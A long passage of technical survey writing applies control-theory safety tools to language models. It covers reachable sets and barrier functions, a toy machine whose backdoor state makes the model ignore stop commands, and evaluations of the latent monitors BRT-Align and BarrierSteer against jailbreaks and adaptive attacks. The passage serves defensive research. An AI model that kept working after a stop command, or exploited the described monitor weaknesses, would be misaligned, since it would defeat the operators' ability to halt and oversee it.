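In *Viability Theory*, Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011) distinguish a direct and an inverse approach to studying a system's trajectories. In the direct approach, a researcher gathers as many facts as possible about the trajectories from each starting state. They warn that this can take a lot of effort and be useless, since nobody can keep so many observations in mind, and that a property may hold from one starting state but not from a nearby one. In the inverse approach, the researcher fixes a property,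 such as never failing, and looks for all the starting states from which at least one trajectory, or every trajectory, has it.

### Forward from the start

The reachable set contains every state a system could reach from a given start. Engineers call it the forward reachable set when they also compute backwards. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) point out in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* that a simulation follows one trajectory at a time, whereas a reachable set covers whole groups of them. If the forward set contains no failure, the system is safe from that start. Bansal and colleagues mention that engineers may instead check a larger set that contains it. This can produce a false alarm but cannot miss a failure.

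In the five-state machine, the model is answering (A), refusing (R), running its backdoor (B), stopped (S) or failed (F). From A, one turn can lead to A, R, S or B, and a second turn can lead to F. The forward set therefore contains all five states, which correctly shows that failure is possible. But the set includes states reachable through any of the operator's choices, good or bad, so it contains F even though the model never reaches F if the operator stops it on the first turn.

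The forward set also depends on where the analyst starts and which inputs they allow. If they start from A and allow only ordinary and harmful requests, the forward set contains A, R and S but not the backdoor. A list of normal states can therefore still determine which states the analysis covers.

### Backward from failure

Mitchell and colleagues' main example is air traffic control. Two aircraft count as colliding when they are within five miles of each other horizontally, the separation that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires. The analyst needs this failure set and the equations of motion, but no description of ordinary traffic, to calculate every arrangement of the two aircraft that will end in failure whatever the controlled one does. This region extends many miles in front of an aircraft but hardly at all behind it, because aircraft always move forward.

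This region is the backward reachable tube. For a time limit T and a failure set F, it is

{ x : the disturbance has a strategy such that, for every control u, x(t) is in F at some time t ≤ T }.

The words "at some time" matter because a backward reachable set in the narrower sense contains only the states that lead to failure at exactly time T. A system could enter the failure set, leave it before T, and still pass a test based on that narrower set. For example, if T is turn 10, a model that publishes a password on turn 3 and is harmless on turn 10 would pass. To rule this out, Mitchell and colleagues let the adversary freeze the system at any moment, so that a trajectory cannot leave the failure set once it has entered.

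The tube also depends on the time limit. The steady push of 0.6 took about 17 units of time to get the ball over the hilltop, so the bottom of the dip is outside the tube when T = 10 but inside it when there is no time limit.

For the machine, the calculation starts with F and adds every other state that must lead there whatever the operator does, which is only B. The next step adds any state that must lead to B or F. The operator can stop from either A or R, so neither is added, and the tube is {B, F}.

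B is in the tube because of where its transitions lead. The analyst did not have to decide whether B is normal, guess how a model might get into it or estimate how often that happens. The tube also covers a model that starts in B. The calculation produces the set of safe states, whereas the argument from normal states needs one as an input.

### Sets that a system can stay in

The states outside the tube should form an invariant set, which engineers define in two ways. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) calls a set forward invariant if the system stays in it under one particular controller, and controlled invariant if some controller could keep it there. The set {A, R, S} is controlled invariant because the operator can always stop. It is not forward invariant under an operator who always continues, because the trigger can take the model to B.

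Neither version of invariance implies safety. The set {F} is also invariant, since a model that has failed stays failed. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) therefore calls an invariant set safe only if it also lies within the constraints, which here means outside the failure set.

Many sets may satisfy both conditions, and {S} is one of them. The largest is the most useful. Let K be the set of all states that are not failures. In *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (1999), Aubin defines the viability kernel of K as the set of states from which at least one trajectory remains in K forever, and proves that it is the largest subset of K with this property. If the kernel is empty, every trajectory eventually leaves K, and K is called a "repeller".

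The theory dates from 1976 and grew out of the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Aubin and colleagues translated "chance" as the range of ways a system might move from each state, and "necessity" as the requirement that it stay in K. They had economies and living things in mind as much as machines.

The viability kernel and the tube describe the same boundary. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that when there is no disturbance and the tube has no time limit, the states outside the tube form the largest safe controlled invariant set.

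Suppose the ball fails if it gets 2 away from the bottom of the dip, and a person can push it with a force of up to 0.2. The viability kernel, where some sequence of pushes keeps the ball from failing, extends to 1.09 on either side, and a competent operator can choose those pushes. If the person is careless or hostile, the ball is sure never to fail only if it starts within 0.88 of the bottom, where the dip can hold it against every sequence of pushes. Aubin and colleagues call this smaller set the invariance kernel.

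### The kernel with an adversary

Most systems have both an operator and a disturbance, so the analyst needs the set of states from which the operator can avoid failure forever, whatever the disturbance does. Viability theorists call this set the discriminating kernel. Mitchell and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the operator and the disturbance, and they describe their method as equivalent. For the ball, an adversary who can push with a force of 0.1 reduces the limit from 1.09 to 1.05, and one who can push with a force of 0.3 reduces it to 0.95. The set is empty if the force can exceed 0.585.

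To compute it, the analyst measures how close the system comes to failure, not just whether it fails. Let h(x) now be any function of the state that is negative on the failure set and positive elsewhere. For the boat in the river, h could be the distance to the edge of the rock, with a minus sign for points inside. A trajectory fails if h is ever negative, so only the lowest value of h along it matters. Let V(x) be this lowest value for a trajectory starting at x, when the operator acts to make it as high as possible and the disturbance acts to make it as low as possible.

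Now divide a trajectory into the present state and everything after it. Its lowest value is the smaller of two numbers: h(x), which no choice can change any more, and the lowest value from the next turn on. The next state is f(x, u, d), and the best result the operator can secure from there is V(f(x, u, d)). Therefore

V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) gives the same equation without d, for robots that face no adversarial disturbance. The operator can avoid failure forever from any state where V is positive, and states where V is negative are in the tube.

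The equation has more than one solution, and the correct one is the largest. On the five-state machine, a function that is −1 everywhere also satisfies the equation, but it would classify even a permanently stopped model as unsafe. The analyst finds the largest solution by starting from V₀ = h and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, so that Vₙ gives the value the operator can guarantee over the next n turns.

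On the machine, let h be −1 at F and +1 everywhere else.

| | A | R | B | S | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V₀ = h | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| V₁ | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| V₂ | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

In the first round B drops to −1, because both of the operator's choices lead to F. In the second round the value of A depends on V₁. Stopping leads to S, which is worth +1. Continuing leads to A, R or B, depending on the input, and the worst of these is worth −1. The operator chooses the better option, so A stays at +1, and R does for the same reason. No values have changed since the previous round, so the calculation is complete.

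A and R are safe only if the operator stops the model at once, which means it never does any work. The calculation does cover every state of the machine.

Aubin and colleagues would accept stopping the model in some cases. They treat unforeseeable rare events as disturbances that must always be avoided, and appeal to the precautionary principle, under which one may forbid a dangerous action without waiting for proof of harm, "whatever the economic cost". A company that sells the model will not accept stopping it. Computer scientists have long distinguished safety from liveness. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) explains that safety means that bad things do not happen, and liveness that good things eventually do. A stopped model is completely safe but has no liveness.

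### Who knows what, and when

The operator's difficulty comes from the order of the two operations. With "max over u" on the outside, the operator commits to a command first, and the input is then the worst one for that command. If the operator can read the input and recognise the trigger before choosing, the order is reversed:

V(x) = min{ h(x), min over d of max over u of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

In state A, the operator can now continue on an ordinary or a harmful request and stop on the trigger. Each move leads to a state with value +1. V(A) is the same as before, but the model can keep working until a trigger arrives. The second order is never worse for the operator than the first, because an operator who sees the input can ignore it.

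Recognising the trigger does not guarantee that any work gets done, because an adversary can send it on the first turn and force a stop. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) defines a set for this stronger requirement, the backward reach-avoid tube, which contains the states from which the controller can reach a goal despite the disturbance while avoiding unsafe states. If anybody may send the trigger at any time, and the goal is to finish a task that needs at least one more turn, no state of the machine belongs to this set. To guarantee useful work, an operator has to limit who can write to the model as well as read what they write.

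Stopping is always safe on this machine, so the safe states are the same in either order and only the permitted commands differ. If stopping could cause failure, the order could also determine whether a state is safe. Suppose the model is moving a database, and stopping it on any turn without a trigger destroys the data, which counts as failure. An operator who must choose before seeing the input has no safe command in A, because stopping fails if the request is ordinary and continuing leads to B if it is the trigger. V(A) is therefore −1. An operator who sees the input first can continue until a trigger arrives and then stop, so V(A) is +1.

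Published definitions of the tube differ in the order of their quantifiers. In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, a state is in the tube if for every control there is a disturbance that causes failure. In *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021), a state is in the tube if a single disturbance causes failure for every control. The difference matters for the database machine if u and d are whole sequences, fixed in advance. State A is then in the first tube, because for every sequence of commands some sequence of inputs causes failure, but not in the second, because no single sequence of inputs causes failure for every sequence of commands.

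Mitchell and colleagues compared several assumptions about how the operator's moves and the disturbance's moves can depend on each other. If both sides fix their whole sequences blindly, the result is useless for an operator who reacts to events. If the disturbance can depend on the operator's entire plan, it can respond to moves the operator has not yet made. They chose the version that Bansal and colleagues later adopted, in which the disturbance can depend on the operator's present move but not on later ones. But the operator knows the disturbance's strategy and has at least the information from watching the state. This version deliberately gives the disturbance a slight advantage that most real disturbances lack, because it is better to slightly overestimate the unsafe set than to underestimate it.

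Seeing the other side's move first often makes no difference. According to the CMU Intent Lab, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, it matters only when the effects of the control and the disturbance cannot be separated. The pushes on the ball add up, so neither side gains by seeing the other's push first. A command and a trigger do not add up, because what the command does depends on whether the trigger is present. For a language model, the analyst therefore has to decide who sees what before calculating anything.

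The central theorem of this field states that the tube consists of the points where V is zero or less. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the 2005 version omits a needed assumption, that for any given state and control, the velocities the disturbance can produce form a convex set, with no gaps. In the paper's counterexample, a steady current carries a boat like ours straight towards a rock the size of a single point. The operator can steer sideways at any speed up to one, while the adversary must always push at full speed to one side or the other. The operator can avoid the rock by waiting until the adversary has pushed the boat off its line and then steering in the same direction to keep it off, although the boat is lost according to the old theorem.

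That error was on the side of caution, but a similar one in theorems about reaching a goal could lead an analyst to count on a success that the disturbance can prevent. Both errors concern only points where V is exactly zero, and Hirsch and colleagues think practitioners need not worry about them. The calculation on the five-state machine, which moves in steps through a finite number of states, does not need the assumption.

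### Barrier functions

To find V, the analyst has to solve for all states together. Engineers who already have a set in mind can often prove it safe with less work by using a barrier function. Ames and colleagues trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Let C be the set where some smooth function h is zero or more, so that h = 0 on its boundary, and suppose the slope of h is not zero there. Then, for a system without inputs, C is invariant exactly when

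h′ ≥ 0 at every point of the boundary,

where h′ is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. A trajectory can leave C only across the boundary, and at the boundary it is never heading outwards.

With an operator, it is enough that at every state there is some control u for which

h′(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside C, h may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. Any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys this inequality keeps the system in C.

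For the ball, let C be the interval from −1.05 to 1.05, with h(x) = 1.1025 − x² and α(h) = h. At x = 0.9 the operator may push to the right with the full force of 0.2. At 1.0 the inequality limits a push to the right to 0.05, and at 1.05 it requires a push to the left of at least 0.11. An engineer can use any controller, even a carelessly designed one, and add a filter that changes each command only as much as the inequality requires. The method's main attraction is that it leaves most of the ball's motion unrestricted.

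The condition also applies outside C, where h is negative. There the inequality requires h to rise, which moves the system back towards C. Ames and colleagues value this because noise and model errors can push a real system out of a set that it should never leave. But the return is guaranteed only where the operator can satisfy the inequality. At 1.07 this takes a push to the left of about 0.175, which the operator can supply, but at 1.08 it takes 0.21, which is more than they have.

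Ames and colleagues assume that the control enters the equations of motion linearly, and their conditions include no disturbance. They also prove a partial converse, which says that if some controller keeps a closed, bounded set invariant, and a smooth function with a non-zero slope on the boundary describes that set, then this function meets their condition inside the set. In such cases, a failed search for a barrier function means the engineer has tried the wrong set.

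For systems that move in steps, *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives the condition

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − η) h(x(t)), with η between 0 and 1.

On the five-state machine, the function h that is −1 at F and +1 elsewhere is not a barrier function, because at B it drops from +1 to −1 on the next turn whatever the operator does. A monitor that measured only the distance from failure would rate B as highly as A. V is a barrier function here, because stopping in A or R leads from a value of +1 to another +1. V is also a barrier function in general, because by its own equation V(x) never exceeds the value the operator can secure on the next turn, so some command always prevents V from falling.

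### What the analyst has to supply

These methods don't need a list of normal states, but they do need a failure set, a model of the dynamics that is valid everywhere outside that set, and a bound on the disturbance. An error in any of these three can again leave out abnormal states.

If the analyst forgets a kind of failure, h is positive where it should be negative, and V will classify some states as safe even though failure is unavoidable from them. The analysis therefore still depends on a list, but it is a list of failures rather than their possible causes. This is an improvement because people can often say what they want to avoid without knowing what might cause it. Someone who has never heard of the rare phrase can still specify that the model must not keep working after a stop command. But failures can also be hard to specify, especially when they depend on what an output does in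 the world.

The dynamics are harder to specify. Aubin observes that whether a set is viable depends only on how the system behaves within it. Here the set is K, which includes every abnormal state short of failure. On the twin of the five-state machine, the stop command still works in B, so V(B) is +1, and an operator who can tell A from B may let the model work and stop it when the backdoor becomes active. On the original machine, V(B) is −1 and the operator has to stop the model at once. The analyst cannot determine from tests without the trigger which row for B is right.

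An analyst who does not know the row can treat it as part of the disturbance and assume the worst, as Mitchell and colleagues do with uncertain quantities. They warn that this can be too pessimistic, since an adversary in the equations may change a quantity from moment to moment when the real one is fixed. For B, the worst case is the original machine, so the operator again has to stop at once. The more states an analyst knows nothing about, the more of them this rule classifies as unsafe. A language model's weights provide the missing information in principle, but only if somebody can compute a tube from them.

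Finally, the analyst has to decide what the disturbance can do. For text, the widest bound is every string up to the maximum length the model accepts. The analyst may prefer a smaller set, such as the plausible inputs, so that the model can do some useful work.

Suppose the analyst of the five-state machine allows only ordinary and harmful requests. B still has a value of −1, but it can no longer be reached from A or R. Continuing from A now leads at worst to A or R, which both have a value of +1, so the operator may let the model run indefinitely. V(A) is +1, as it was when the analysis included the trigger phrase. V(A) alone therefore does not show whether the model is safe if the operator stops it immediately or safe as long as nobody types the phrase.

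## Can these notions be applied to a large language model?

Computing V for the five-state machine took two rounds on a table with five columns. A language model with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000 tokens would need a column for each of its 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ contexts. Nobody can store such a table, since Soatto and colleagues put the number of particles in the universe at about 10⁷⁰. Finding a tube for a language model therefore requires reasoning about many contexts at once or using an approximation.

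### The cost of an exact answer

For systems with continuous states, engineers usually compute V on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a boat with two coordinates for position and two for velocity needs 100⁴ (a hundred million) points, which a laptop can handle. Every extra dimension multiplies that number by 100. The activations at a single layer of a language model have a thousand dimensions or more, and a grid over a thousand dimensions has about 10³⁰¹ points even with only two points per dimension. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* rules out grids for this reason.

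Verification tools avoid the grid by working with the network's formula. Much of this work concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once an analyst fixes which units do which, the network becomes linear, and standard methods solve linear problems quickly. But a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a straightforward solver may end up considering all of them.

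*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) reduced the work by delaying the split into cases for as long as possible. Its solver handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, taken from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The paper also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but every known method for ruling out all counterexamples takes exponential time in the worst case. Particular networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case, so the theorem doesn't make verification hopeless.

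### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Thirteen tools took part. In a typical task, a tool receives an image classifier, one image and a small number ε. It has to prove that changing each pixel by at most ε never changes the classification, or find a change that does. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The time limits for a benchmark's tasks may total at most six hours. The benchmarks still included the ACAS Xu networks, alongside image classifiers and a vision transformer.

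The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, supports transformers, the type of network that language models use, so the layer types are not the main obstacle. A proof about one image covers only a small box of images around it, whereas a proof of avoidance for a language model has to cover every context. Contexts don't fit into a small box, because changing one token can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

A language model also runs once for every token it writes, and each run takes the text written so far as input. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express a property that involves several runs of the same network. The new version can, but a property of a 500-token reply would involve 500 runs.

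Rounding causes a further problem, because many verification methods assume exact real numbers, which computers only approximate. To allow for this, Ladner and colleagues gave full points to a counterexample that worked only if they allowed an error of up to 10⁻⁴ in the network's output, but did not let it refute another tool's proof. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one a language model picks, and the rest of the text may then have little in common with what exact arithmetic would have produced. A proof about the exact formula might therefore not hold for the model that a company runs.

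### Does undecidability settle the matter?

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. It follows that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever enter a given failure set. This does not imply that nobody could ever verify a particular language model.

But the theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. A model with a fixed window and a finite vocabulary has finitely many contexts. If it always picks the most likely token, each context and input lead to exactly one next context, as on the five-state machine. The calculation of V must then end, because it stops when a round adds no contexts to the tube, and there are only finitely many to add. An agent that writes notes to files has more memory than its window, but a limit on the number of steps also limits how much it can write.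 Whether such a system can reach a failure is therefore decidable. Soatto and colleagues describe a similar exhaustive search as "trivial in theory but impossible in practice".

Undecidability is therefore the wrong reason for pessimism. A problem that is merely too large may have a shortcut, as the ball in the dip does. Nobody has found one for a large language model, but Turing's theorem doesn't rule one out.

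Randomness is harder to deal with. If the model samples its tokens, a guarantee of avoidance has to hold for every possible draw. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so sampling could produce any text, and every context in which the operator lets the model keep writing would belong to the tube. To get a useful answer, analysts have to either remove the randomness or accept a probability instead of a guarantee. BRT-Align, the method in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, removes the randomness by always taking the most likely token.

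### Acting before the boundary

Soatto and colleagues outlined an approximate approach in 2023. They first consider "censure", in which a classifier blocks toxic text on its way into or out of the model. They say censure gives no guarantee in general and may come too late, because the classifier's boundary is not sharp. They therefore add a second control, which the bot or its designer chooses after seeing both the context and the user's latest message, so the operator has the advantage of moving after the user.

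To act early, the designer needs a way to score unfinished text. Soatto and colleagues suggest running the model forward from the current context to estimate the probability that the text will end in a toxic state. If 30 of 100 continuations turn out toxic, the designer can step in before the model has written anything offensive.

This proposal would work on some unanticipated abnormal states. Suppose the rare phrase has just appeared in a conversation with the stop-command model. An operator who copies the context, adds a stop command and runs the copy will see it keep working. The operator doesn't need to know which phrase caused this, because the test uses the model's real state and weights. But running many continuations at every step takes a lot of compute, and they don't show what will happen if a user types the phrase later. The operator also still needs an external switch to stop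 the model.

Soatto and colleagues want the second control to interfere as little as possible with harmless conversations, but their formula doesn't achieve this. It multiplies the size of each change by e^φ − 1, where φ is close to 1 for toxic text and close to 0 for tame text. At φ = 0 the factor is zero, so the designer can change a tame conversation by any amount without penalty. A factor that shrinks as φ grows would fix this.

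The argument that a bot must know toxic states to avoid them relies on the fact that people can recognise toxicity but can't write down a procedure that defines it. A classifier therefore has to learn it from examples, and the bot must see as much toxic text as possible. Kinds of toxicity missing from the examples may then fall outside the learned failure set. But the argument doesn't apply to a failure such as continuing to work after a stop command, which an engineer can define with a simple rule and no examples.

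### A tube learned from examples

BRT-Align replaces the simulated continuations with a neural network that estimates V from the model's layer 20 activations for the latest token. These activations are only part of the full state, because later tokens also depend on what the model has stored about earlier ones. So two contexts can produce the same layer 20 activations and still lead to different continuations.

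The failure set comes from a classifier for offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets. If c is the probability it gives that the text so far is offensive, the margin is ℓ = 0.5 − c, which is zero or less when the text counts as a failure. The main version of the method then trains V on recorded replies so that

V(z_t) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z_t) + γ min{ ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1}) },

where z_t is the activations at step t and γ = 0.99. With γ = 1, this is the earlier equation for V without the operator's maximum and the disturbance's minimum. It estimates where the model will go if nobody intervenes. This is suitable for an alarm, since an operator wants to know about failures that they can still prevent. But it leaves out anyone who might add hostile text along the way.

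When V falls to a threshold, BRT-Align tries random changes to the activations, up to a fixed size, and keeps the one that gives the highest V. It makes no changes while V is above the threshold.

The method needs no access to the underlying model's training, and its developers tested it on five open-weight models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. On Llama2-7b, the monitor flagged 98.5% of the replies that the classifier counted as offensive and passed 75.0% of the others. If 100 replies in 1,000 are offensive, the monitor would raise about 98 correct alarms and 225 false ones. On average, the alarm came 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful completion, enough time for a program to react but not for a person.

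Steering worked less reliably. Among prompts that had led to offensive replies, it made 84.8% of the replies from Qwen2-1.5B inoffensive, but only 54.0% of those from Falcon-7B. Some replies also became strange. When a prompt began to ask how the reader would feel, the steered Llama2-7b continued with "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm", which counts as a success by the classifier's standard.

The same classifier defined the failures for training and scored the results, so a harm that it misses doesn't count in either place. One of the test sets, UltraSafety, contains 3,000 jailbreak prompts written as harmful instructions. The classifier counted at most 4.05% of any unsteered model's replies to them as unsafe. This is probably partly because it looks for offensive wording, so polite instructions for making a poison might pass.

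BRT-Align was trained on prompts from one dataset and also did well on two others, so it carries over to new prompts. But the failure set was the same throughout, and no model had a planted trigger. The developers say they still have to extend the method to other harms, including jailbreaks, and test it against adversaries who adapt to it.

For the stop-command model, a developer could replace the tweet classifier with the simple rule about stop commands. But if none of the recorded conversations contained the rare phrase, V would learn that the model always stops. When the phrase appeared, V would assign a value to activations unlike any it had trained on, and nothing in its training would make that value negative.

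### Barriers learned from labelled replies

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) learn a barrier function instead. They collect a model's activations, again at layer 20, while it writes safe and unsafe replies. They then train a small network b to be positive or zero on activations from safe replies and negative on those from unsafe replies. They label whole replies, so every token of an unsafe reply counts as unsafe, even a harmless opening word.

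While the model writes, let Δ be the change in its activations from one token to the next. The method, called BarrierSteer, replaces Δ with the closest change u that satisfies

∇b · u + αb ≥ 0,

where ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest and α sets the strength of the steering. For a single barrier, the solution is

u = Δ + max{ 0, −(∇b · Δ + αb) } ∇b / ‖∇b‖².

Suppose ∇b has length one, b is 2, α is 0.01 and the model's own change would lower b by 0.5. The inequality allows a fall of only 0.02, so the method adds 0.48 in the direction of ∇b. If b is −2 instead, the inequality requires a rise of only 0.02, or 1% of the shortfall. Tran and colleagues therefore say one step of steering may not bring an unsafe state back into the safe set.

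They took 400 harmful behaviours from a standard test, used 320 for training and kept 80 for evaluation. The training data included attacks by nine methods. A tenth method, which searches for prompts that work against the defended model, appeared only in the evaluation. The table shows how often the nine known methods succeeded on the 80 new behaviours, and how often the tenth method succeeded.

| Model | Nine known methods, no steering | Nine known methods, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no steering | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
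|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62.0% | 24.8% |

The method nearly always worked against known attacks, even for behaviours not used in training. Its success against the new attack depended heavily on the model. A developer who tested Gemma with only the nine known attacks would have seen none succeed, but the new attack succeeded more than half the time. That rate varied by about 23 percentage points between training runs. The new attack is also adaptive, meaning it optimises against the barrier, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in protection comes from the attack's novelty alone.

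Stronger steering blocks more attacks but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate of the adaptive attack to 2.7%. But the model refused 76.9% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 27.6% without steering, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. Taken to the extreme, this is like the operator making the five-state machine safe by stopping it. Even at the weaker setting, Qwen's score on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, although the other three models lost little.

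There is also some evidence that a barrier can work against kinds of harm it wasn't trained on. Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. With no barrier, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful replies to 22.8% of test prompts from all 14 categories. With one barrier, the rate was 4.7% on average, and with all 14 combined it was 0.9%. Harmful replies probably have enough in common that training on one kind helps with others.

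A barrier might therefore catch a backdoor that makes a model write harmful text, because the reply could look familiar even if the trigger doesn't. None of the experiments tested this. A barrier is less likely to work for the stop-command model, which fails by continuing ordinary work. The model's activations might look much the same as they did before the stop command, when that work was wanted.

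Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer does not provide a worst-case safety guarantee. A guarantee would need a barrier whose safe set matches the safety of the text for every possible prompt and reply, which they consider unrealistic for two reasons. First, the safety data are finite, while the space of possible replies and activations is extremely large, so a learned barrier cannot certify every trajectory. Second, even if the activations at layer 20 look safe, the later layers and the choice of tokens can still produce unsafe text.

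They prove that, under assumptions about how the activations change over one step, steering locally preserves the barrier condition for the learned set once that condition holds. As with activation capping, the set may still contain failures. Engineers who use barriers on robots usually know the shape of the obstacle, so proving that a robot stays in the set also proves that it avoids collisions. Here the set is an estimate, and the proof doesn't establish how good that estimate is.

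### Failures measured in the world

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines failure by what happens after the model produces text, so the definition doesn't require labelled examples of harmful text. For a car, failure is a collision. For a shopping assistant that must leave its user enough to live on, the failure set contains every bank balance below the monthly cost of living, and the margin ℓ is the distance between the actual balance and that limit.

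Pandya and colleagues then use reinforcement learning in simulation to train a guardrail with two parts. One estimates the lowest margin that will follow from an action, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. The other proposes a safer action when that estimate is zero or less. The second part is needed because refusing to act is not always safe. An agent that refuses to steer a car away from an obstacle, for example, causes a crash. The model moving a database posed the same problem.

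In tests on simulated driving, online shopping and advice to a human driver, the guardrails reportedly detected danger more reliably than ones trained on features of the text, without making the agents worse at their tasks. A single guardrail can protect several different agents because it doesn't need their weights or training data.

This separation helps against backdoors because the guardrail judges the action an agent proposes, whatever led the agent to propose it. If a rare phrase makes the shopping agent try to empty the account, the guardrail only has to recognise the effect of the purchase, not the phrase. But Pandya and colleagues build the guardrail from a language model too, and it has abnormal states of its own. It reads a text description of the situation, so text that misleads the agent might also mislead the guardrail.

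Simulation also limits which dynamics the guardrail can learn. If no simulated shop ever charges a card twice, the guardrail won't learn to keep money back for a double charge. Pandya and colleagues use an equation that averages over what might happen next instead of taking the worst case. For simplicity, they also assume that the agent's internal record corresponds to a single state of the world. They note that dropping this assumption leads to the worst-case version of V.

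Experiments with robots suggest how large the errors of a learned V can be. Tabbara and colleagues trained a filter to keep a simulated robot arm away from whichever objects an instruction named. In one version, the filter received the exact positions of all objects and an exact formula for the distance to a collision. The arm still hit a forbidden object in 46% of episodes on a grasping task, compared with 76% without a filter. Because the failure set and the state were both known exactly, the remaining errors came from what the filter had learned.

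In another version, the filter saw only camera images. When the experimenters drove the arm towards the forbidden object, the arm hit it in 26% of episodes if the object had appeared in the filter's training and in 52% if it had not. Tabbara and colleagues say that their filter does not guarantee that the robot will obey the instruction. The filter generalised better on a task with coloured blocks. With three blocks, it kept the robot to the prescribed order about as often when two of the colours were new as when all three were familiar.

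They also tried asking general-purpose models whether an image showed a violation, instead of using a formula for failure. The best of the eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56.4% of the failures, and several others classified almost every image as safe. Newer models may well do better, but for now a developer who used such a model to define the failure set would leave many failures out of it.

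### The case for formal control theory

Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment. On this view, red-teaming and similar tests show that a model is safe under particular conditions but prove nothing about others. Researchers also lack a shared mathematical language, which makes it hard to compare safety methods or predict how they will interact. Perrier proposes sorting these methods into ten layers, from hardware at the bottom to society at the top, and using control theory to analyse the connections between the layers.

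An example with two layers shows what this would involve. Let w_t be the model's weights during training, u_t the update that the developer chooses, and y_t a measure of behaviour, such as a toxicity score. Perrier assumes that

w_{t+1} = w_t − u_t + ξ_t and y_t = c · w_t + v_t,

where ξ_t and v_t are random noise and c is a known list of numbers. For systems like this, control theory has a complete solution. A developer who can observe only y_t can estimate the weights with a standard method, the Kalman filter, and then calculate the update that minimises the expected cost.

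Perrier calls this a toy model, and it omits the prompt, which matters most for abnormal states. In the equation for y_t, the language model's behaviour depends only on its weights and on noise, so the effect of a backdoor would have to be part of the noise v_t. That noise follows a bell curve, whereas a trigger has no effect until it appears and then changes the behaviour drastically. A controller that minimises an expected cost will also allow a risk of disaster if the probability is low enough.

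Perrier answers the objection that language models are too large and irregular for control theory by pointing to its methods for uncertain systems. Stochastic control works with probabilities, robust control tolerates errors up to a known bound, and model predictive control plans only a few steps ahead to keep the computation manageable. Perrier argues that approximate models can still provide useful bounds, and that high-probability bounds may be more practical for language models than absolute guarantees.

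The learned filters give some support to this position. On Llama2-7b, one earlier method flagged nearly every reply as unsafe and another flagged almost none, while BRT-Align distinguished safe from unsafe replies fairly well. The formal approach also makes it easier to see what is missing, because Tran and colleagues can name the assumption their guarantee depends on, which most tests of refusals don't allow.

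But Perrier hopes above all for assurances that generalise to new situations, and the filters have not provided these. The theorem behind BarrierSteer holds for both Gemma-2-9B and Llama2-7B, yet the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma and 1.6% on Llama. The protection depended on how well the barrier had learned to recognise harm, which control theory did not determine.

Robust control doesn't fill this gap either, because it needs a bound on how far the real system can differ from the analyst's model of it. Such a bound is reasonable for a car whose weight is known to within 10%. For a language model that may have a backdoor, the bound has to be so wide that the operator's only option is to stop the model immediately, as on the five-state machine. The guarantees depend on models of AI agents that are tractable but faithful, which Perrier lists as a task for future research.

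Perrier's proposal is most convincing for the lower layers of the stack, which include resource limits and sandboxes (closed environments in which a program can do little damage). The software that passes an agent's commands to a server can be simple enough for an engineer to list its states and know its rules exactly. The engineer can then treat the language model as the disturbance, assume it may output any text, and compute which commands the software must block. The result holds even if the model has a backdoor, because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the model. Blocking commands can prevent an agent from deleting a database, but not from giving someone dangerous advice, because that harm depends on what the text means to the reader.

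## Can a probability bound stand in for full coverage?

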